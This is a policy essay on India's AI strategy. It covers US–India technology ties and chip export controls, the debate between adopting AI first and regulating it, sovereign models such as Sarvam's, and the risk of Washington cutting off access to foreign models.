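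By late 2026 TRUST, India's bilateral initiative with the United States, was struggling, although India had joined a larger American-led group. In October, Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit, US National Security Council* (2026) reported that a White House team was likely to visit New Delhi to "revive" technology ties, twenty months after TRUST was announced. Washington was meanwhile promoting Pax Silica, a wider initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. In IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, said India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner" and named chip manufacturing and critical mineral processing as areas for joint work. In November India joined nine other countries in a related declaration, which covers critical minerals, chip design and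 energy networks, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

### Access to chips

On 6 January 2025, in his last speech abroad as national security adviser, Sullivan predicted that the partnership with India would be "the most consequential of the 21st century", according to *Getting the iCET Done* (India's World, 2025). That month the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which put India in its second tier. Countries in that tier could import only limited computing power unless they housed it in secure facilities that met American standards.

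*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, from the Bengaluru policy institute Takshashila, explains how the limits worked. One route allowed India the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, until 2027, and twice as many if the two governments signed an agreement. Operators that met strict security conditions could import more through a separate route, so 50,000 was not an absolute ceiling, though people often discussed it as one. But the allowance measured computing power, so newer chips would use it up faster. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) cites an unnamed American chip executive who expected it to cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The rule also barred each American cloud company from placing more than 7 percent of its capacity in any one country, which threatened the plans of companies that already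 had large operations in India.

Indian officials had expected better from a partner. As Chaudhuri describes their reaction, iCET was supposed to give India preferential treatment, but the rule gave it low priority. India's supporters in the White House had lost to colleagues who were designing global controls with China in mind. The rule also worked against TRUST, as participants at the April 2025 summit had complained.

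Chaudhuri and Mohanty wanted to keep the rule but change it. They thought its purpose, to stop chip smuggling and keep AI model training out of adversaries' hands, "remains sound". They wanted caps that took account of a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States, and simpler paperwork for companies that already had safeguards. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for something similar from an American perspective: keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better, because dropping most controls and tightening them too far both carried serious risks.

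The Trump administration scrapped the rule just before it was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. According to Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, American officials thought it was too burdensome to enforce and would damage relations with second-tier countries. The second reason suggests that diplomacy helped, but there was also strong domestic pressure to simplify the rule, so India's complaints may have made little difference.

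In December 2025 Chaudhuri was cautiously optimistic about whatever would replace it. In ANI's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), he pointed to large, newly announced investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and argued that India needed pragmatic export controls if it was to become a major hub for data centres. The argument is sound, if limited, because a company that spends billions on buildings and power lines needs some confidence that it can get chips for its data centres and replace them when they age.

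A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the government made its text public. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). India is not one of the five, but BIS (2026), the American agency that issued the rule, says the target is data centres in third countries. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, so an Indian hub would have to watch its customers as well as its suppliers.

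### Digital infrastructure as something to offer

India has to ask other countries for advanced chips, but it can offer them DPI. Chaudhuri and Bhandari argue more generally that India could supply technology to countries that want greater transparency, and that American officials value it as a voice of the Global South. By the same reasoning, a government that adopts an Indian design for its identity or payment system has an alternative to buying a closed one from a foreign company, and India gains goodwill and some influence over standards.

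The main objections come from India's experience with Aadhaar, its biometric identity number. Linking many services to one number makes it easier to track people and makes leaks more harmful. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare payments but struck down a provision that had let private companies demand it. For the poor, the more immediate danger is exclusion, because someone whose fingerprint the machine fails to read may go home without food rations. The model also may not work in other countries. India had a large software industry and a state that could enrol more than a billion people. A smaller country may lack both, as well as a regulator able to protect the data.

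Supporters reply that data-protection law can limit misuse, that officials can accept other proof of identity when a machine fails, and that governments can adapt open-source versions to their own needs. The Philippines and Morocco, for example, have used an open-source identity platform from Bengaluru. Open code is a good answer to the fear of depending on one supplier, but it does much less to prevent exclusion, which depends on whether a local official or shopkeeper accepts the other proof.

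### What happens when Washington changes its mind

India's exposure to American policy is a harder problem for Chaudhuri's argument. In October 2024 he and Bhandari considered what a Trump victory would mean for iCET. They expected a new name and perhaps some short-term trouble over tariffs, but nothing that looked like a "dealbreaker". They also wrote that India's purchases of Russian oil were hardly disputed any more, because senior American officials had told them the purchases helped keep prices steady.

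Ten months later, the Trump administration raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, citing Russian oil as a reason (ITIF, *Reducing Trade Friction Can Strengthen the U.S.–India Technology Partnership*, 2025). The authors had been right about the new name but badly wrong about oil. Their sources were well-placed officials in the previous administration, who could not speak for Trump's.

The damage was uneven. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, describes a crisis in a relationship already strained by a dispute over the India-Pakistan ceasefire of May 2025. Talks on six American maritime patrol aircraft stopped because of the tariffs and resumed after an interim trade deal in February 2026. Yet the two defence ministers renewed a ten-year cooperation agreement in October 2025, while the tariffs were in force, and CNAS judged that the technology partnership remained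 intact. Feigenbaum, the Carnegie vice president, was more doubtful about the politics and thought the trade deal would ease the standoff without restoring trust, according to New India Abroad's *Trust, once damaged, slow to rebuild* (2026).

*As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* (Lalwani 2026) makes the best case that the partnership can survive such shocks. Lalwani, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment's South Asia programme in Washington, accepts that trade talks had stalled, that Indian opinion of the United States was at a record low, and that American overtures to China worried New Delhi. Days before the White House team was due to visit India, the administration had begun a crackdown on Indian technology firms over visas. But cooperation on space, defence production and AI infrastructure continued, and trade grew by almost 12 percent in 2025 to nearly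 $240 billion. Lalwani argues that people underrate the relationship because its failures are public, while its successes are often technical and slow to appear. That may be true, but such successes are also hard to check. The trade figure is weak evidence because it includes seven months before the 50 percent tariff.

Staying out of technology partnerships would not have protected India from any of this, since the tariffs fell on ordinary exports and the diffusion rule applied worldwide. But partnership changes how much India has at stake. The Micron plant can keep running through a diplomatic quarrel, even if tariffs hurt its sales. A data centre needs new chips every few years, and has to buy them under whatever rules Washington has at the time. Chaudhuri and Bhandari's answer is to have several partners. Britain signed a similar technology initiative with India in 2024, South Korea joined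 a three-way dialogue, and France was willing to help with nuclear submarines. India can spread its risks this way when it buys weapons, but it has far fewer alternatives to American AI chips, which are essential to the data centres that TRUST was meant to encourage.

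## The case for spreading AI before regulating it

The adoption-first view is that India should put AI to wide and useful work before it tries to build the most advanced models or regulates heavily. Chaudhuri argued for this in two short interviews with the news agency ANI. He gave the first in December 2025, as director of Carnegie India. He gave the second in December 2026, on the sidelines of Carnegie India's summit, after he had left for the Observer Research Foundation.

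In 2025 he told ANI that Americans and Chinese often discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while India cares about what AI can do today for farmers, patients and students. His example was AI guidance on crop decisions, which he said reached 16 million Indian farmers in 19 or 20 languages. He mostly described the government's thinking on regulation. He called rules "obviously important" and expected some in the end, but doubted that the government wanted to regulate "as the innovation curve is developing".

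A year later, in webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption*, he compared AI models to engines, arguing that the best engine is useless without roads and that India's opportunity is to build the roads. He also expected models to "be commoditised, whether it's Chinese, French, or American". If so, buyers could swap one model for another, and the advantage would go to countries that used them well.

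The case for spreading AI first rests partly on priorities. People who care most about farmers and patients will judge AI by what it does for them, and facts about models can't refute that priority. But the policy also depends on the factual claims that AI services will help large numbers of people, that models will become interchangeable, and that foreign companies will keep supplying them. Delaying regulation makes sense only if the early harms are small or reversible.

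The evidence for the first of these claims is thin. The interview gives no source for Chaudhuri's figure of 16 million, which counts farmers who receive guidance and may include those who ignore it. To show that AI can "actually change the life of farmers", as he put it in 2026, someone would have to compare the harvests or incomes of farmers who had the service with those of similar farmers who did not. Obstacles to spreading AI also remain. *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, from ORF America, the American affiliate of Chaudhuri's new employer, lists infrastructure, connectivity and regulation among the barriers that make private investors unsure of a return.

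### What the centre's researchers recommended

Carnegie India's researchers looked at regulation more closely than Chaudhuri did in these interviews, and they wanted the government to do more. After the 2023 summit, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) complained in *India's AI Strategy* that India had no coherent plan for regulating AI and was answering deepfakes with hurried advisories and legal threats. They wanted it to govern AI "through the prism of risk and safety". They also recalled that an Indian minister had told the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that innovation should not get ahead of regulation. This was nearly the opposite of the position Chaudhuri attributed to the government two years later.

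Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu then interviewed 17 senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, all anonymously, for *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). They thanked Chaudhuri for comments on a draft. Most interviewees agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law yet and that existing laws covered many of the risks, such as impersonation with deepfakes. None of the industry representatives wanted a separate AI law. But interviewees disagreed about whether companies could regulate themselves, and some experts saw gaps in the law. One described a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train AI without the patient's knowledge.

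The government had already made one hasty attempt to regulate AI. In March 2024 it told companies, with immediate effect, to get permission before deploying certain AI models. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued a new one. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the idea had come from another agency, not the electronics ministry, which regulates technology.

Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least six to twelve months. In the meantime they wanted the government to study five kinds of risk:

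- malicious use;
- discrimination by algorithms;
- lack of transparency;
- dependence on a few systems in sectors such as finance and health care;
- loss of human control over autonomous systems.

They also wanted legal powers for the government to impose testing or audits quickly once it had evidence of market failure, and an AI safety institute to supply the expertise. They suggested considering a right to compensation for misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions. They shared Chaudhuri's preference for light regulation, but they limited it to a period of months and listed what the state should build in the meantime.

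Mohanty and Sahu's argument from cost is weak. The only estimate they had was for the European Union's AI Act, at $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, which is at most about 0.02 percent of the EU's annual output. Their argument from state capacity is better. Interviewees said the government lacked technical experts and investigative powers and enforced its rules inconsistently, and a law that nobody can enforce mainly burdens the companies that obey it. Their position on when to act is also in tension with that of a legal expert they quote, who wants rules to respond to risk because rules that respond to harm come after it "has already occurred". Mohanty and Sahu make evidence of harm the condition for new duties.

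In November 2025, twelve months after the paper's publication, the electronics ministry issued its AI Governance Guidelines, continuing the government's voluntary approach. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), the guidelines combine voluntary measures with "techno-legal" tools, meaning rules built into the systems themselves.

Anirudh Suri (2025) disagreed with the adoption-first view on a different point. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, he used published statistics and government documents to argue that India must compete in advanced research as well as in applications. India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications in the 2010s but fifteenth for citations. The government's first three AI research centres were to get about $7 million a year each. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, though by 2022 almost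 a fifth were staying. Suri wanted 25 to 30 universities to train researchers, four to six well-funded centres with globally competitive salaries, and much easier access to government data. The same figures could support Chaudhuri's view, since a country this far behind might do better to spend its money on using AI.

Opinion was also divided at the centre's own summit. Carnegie India (2025) published recommendations after the April meeting. One was to build AI for specific uses instead of chasing benchmark scores. Another was to expand domestic computing power and back promising start-ups for the long term, as China does with its "national champions".

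### The AI Impact Summit

Carnegie India had a documented but modest part in preparing the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. It held a private session in April 2025 and an official pre-summit event, the Innovation Dialogue, that December. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), people who had built AI services for farming, health care and education talked about how hard it was to expand them. Other discussions covered computing power, data quality and digital readiness. Chaudhuri gave the first of his two interviews at the dialogue.

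Many other organisations held such events. *Event Recap* (Omaar and Kertai, 2026) describes an official one in Washington that an American and an Indian think tank organised with Google's sponsorship. Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) covers 22 that the foundation hosted around the world.

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February and concentrated on uses of AI for the Global South, according to The Week's *Pragmatic ethics* (2026). Companies pledged to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and cultures, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The usage data could help check claims like the one about 16 million farmers. Participants in Carnegie India's April session had also wanted voluntary commitments, but these were already customary at AI summits. Its proposal for a safety institute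 was not new either, because the government was already consulting on one in November 2024. Six of the centre's researchers later assessed the summit's results in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

### The "digital colony"

Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, thinks that adopting AI without Indian models weakens the country. When Indians ask a foreign AI system questions, their data leaves the country and helps train the system, which then improves and attracts more Indian users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence", Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). A hundred years ago, India similarly exported cotton and imported cloth. Raghavan is concerned about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build,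 run and control the AI systems on which it depends. If he is right, the spread of AI that Chaudhuri hopes for would deepen India's dependence, because every new user strengthens the foreign supplier.

Suri's research supports part of this. Most of the data Indians produce online sits on the platforms of global technology companies, where Indian developers cannot access it, and Sarvam has had to train its models partly on synthetic data. In June 2026, after Sarvam raised $300 million, Raghavan called for investment in domestic models, computing power and talent, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026).

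A supporter of adoption can answer that data differs from cotton, because India still has the data after a foreign company copies it. An Indian company can also run an open-weight model on servers in India, which keeps users' questions in the country. A farmer who could use a foreign model this season loses something by waiting for an Indian one. Raghavan, who also wants adoption, would reply that foreign models serve Indian users poorly. Most AI is "English first", he said, while about 57 percent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and for many of them it has to work by voice.

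Both sides have commercial interests behind them. Sarvam sells Indian models, and the American companies that sponsored Chaudhuri's summits sell foreign ones. Chaudhuri said in 2026 that leading technology companies see India as one of their largest growth markets.

### Rules for powerful AI now

People who want India to act on safety now can point to the same scale that attracts Chaudhuri. One piece of bad crop advice sent to 16 million farmers could do more damage than any human adviser could. When a government builds facial recognition into a public service, the errors become part of contracts and office routines and are hard to undo. An activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI "requires immediate intervention", and academics they interviewed wanted regulators to step in wherever AI could do irreversible harm.

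If other governments decide how to test powerful models, they will probably test for the languages and dangers they know best. India could ask for more while foreign companies are eager to enter its market. *The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urges the government to use legislation to shape AI safety, both for India's benefit and as an example to other emerging economies.

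Defenders of adoption reply that India is regulating an industry based in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think that wider adoption and managing its consequences are more immediate concerns for India than slowing AI development, because India is not yet building the most advanced systems. That is a good reason for India not to copy a law written for American laboratories, but it doesn't justify leaving hospitals, lenders and the police without rules, since they can do harm with a model that somebody else built.

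The sovereignty view also has a difficulty with safety. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in 2026 and plans one with a trillion, for work that includes cybersecurity and biomolecules, where a capable model can also help an attacker. If Sarvam succeeds, India will need people who know how to test a powerful domestic model.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Sarvam's own business is some of the best evidence for Chaudhuri's prediction. On the day of Raghavan's speech, the company announced that it had opened Token Factory, a service that gives developers access to Sarvam's models and to global ones through a single interface. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam will support several Chinese open-weight models, which caused a dispute because the Indian government had given the company preferential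 access to chips. If customers can switch between an Indian and a Chinese model without rewriting their software, the models are already somewhat like commodities.

This holds for ordinary tasks such as translation or answering a farmer's question, but not for the most powerful models. Raghavan's reason for building a trillion-parameter model is that smaller ones cannot do the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable in cybersecurity that the company limited access to about forty organisations. A bank that wanted to check its defences with Mythos could not simply buy an equivalent from another supplier.

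Even a real commodity can be hard to get. Oil from one country is much like oil from another, yet the United States put tariffs on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. Interchangeable AI models would protect India only if it had several suppliers that no single government could control.

### Can Washington cut off access?

In 2026, after the Mythos announcement, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to another model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Konark Bhandari, Chaudhuri's co-author on iCET, gives this account in *Build, Not Buy* (2026), an article that Carnegie India published in July, after Chaudhuri had left. Bhandari argues that India's AI strategy rests on a little-examined assumption that foreign chips and models will always be available.

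Nandan Nilekani, the architect of Aadhaar, had promoted India as the world's "use-case capital" for AI, a view close to Chaudhuri's. But in mid-June Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that a recent U.S. restriction on advanced AI had lent weight to Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation". Chaudhuri made his prediction about commodities six months later.

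Good relations with Washington had not won India an exemption. India signed Pax Silica on the last day of the AI Impact Summit (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*), but within months it was missing from the Mythos list and subject to the Fable order. Neither singled India out. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, while the US government issued the Fable order, which applied to every foreigner.

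The harm from a cut-off depends on what India relies on. A service that runs on an American company's servers can stop the same day. Downloaded open-weight models and chips already in Indian data centres keep working, though both grow out of date. This favours a middle course, in which India adopts AI quickly but uses models it can run itself wherever the service matters.

Bhandari doubts that buying hardware is enough. The government's AI mission set out to assemble 10,000 of the processors used for AI and had about 38,000 by late 2025, but "compute purchased is not the same as capability built". An Indian model trained on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers. Cost also makes it hard to treat computing power as digital public infrastructure, because fair access rules do not make imported hardware cheap. Bhandari wants India to make something that the AI powers need. One candidate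 is advanced packaging, which places small chips and memory close together to make them faster. It faces fewer export controls than chipmaking tools, and the layers that connect the chips need only an older manufacturing process. This would give India some bargaining power in time, but it would not quickly restore access to a suspended model.

### Which harms can wait for later rules?

Mythos complicates the idea that India can adopt AI first and deal with the harms later. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could threaten an Indian bank or power company whether or not the company uses AI. But an Indian law would not have stopped an American company from building Mythos. India needed early knowledge of what the model could do and time to repair its own systems.

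According to Bhandari, the only organisation outside the United States with access was Britain's AI Safety Institute. India lacked the safety institutes, testing methods and secure infrastructure that might have helped it get access too. One case proves little, and Britain may also have been included because it is one of Washington's closest intelligence allies. Still, the case gives supporters of adoption a self-interested reason to fund safety work, because being able to test a model may help a country get access to it.

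Everyday harms are easier to put right afterwards, but only with some preparation. A farmer who loses a crop to bad advice from an AI system can get compensation if she has a right to claim it and a record of the advice. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs to know that the decision was automated. Mohanty and Sahu's proposals on transparency, compensation and legal powers would cover much of this without a comprehensive AI law, and a government that chose to regulate late would need them most.
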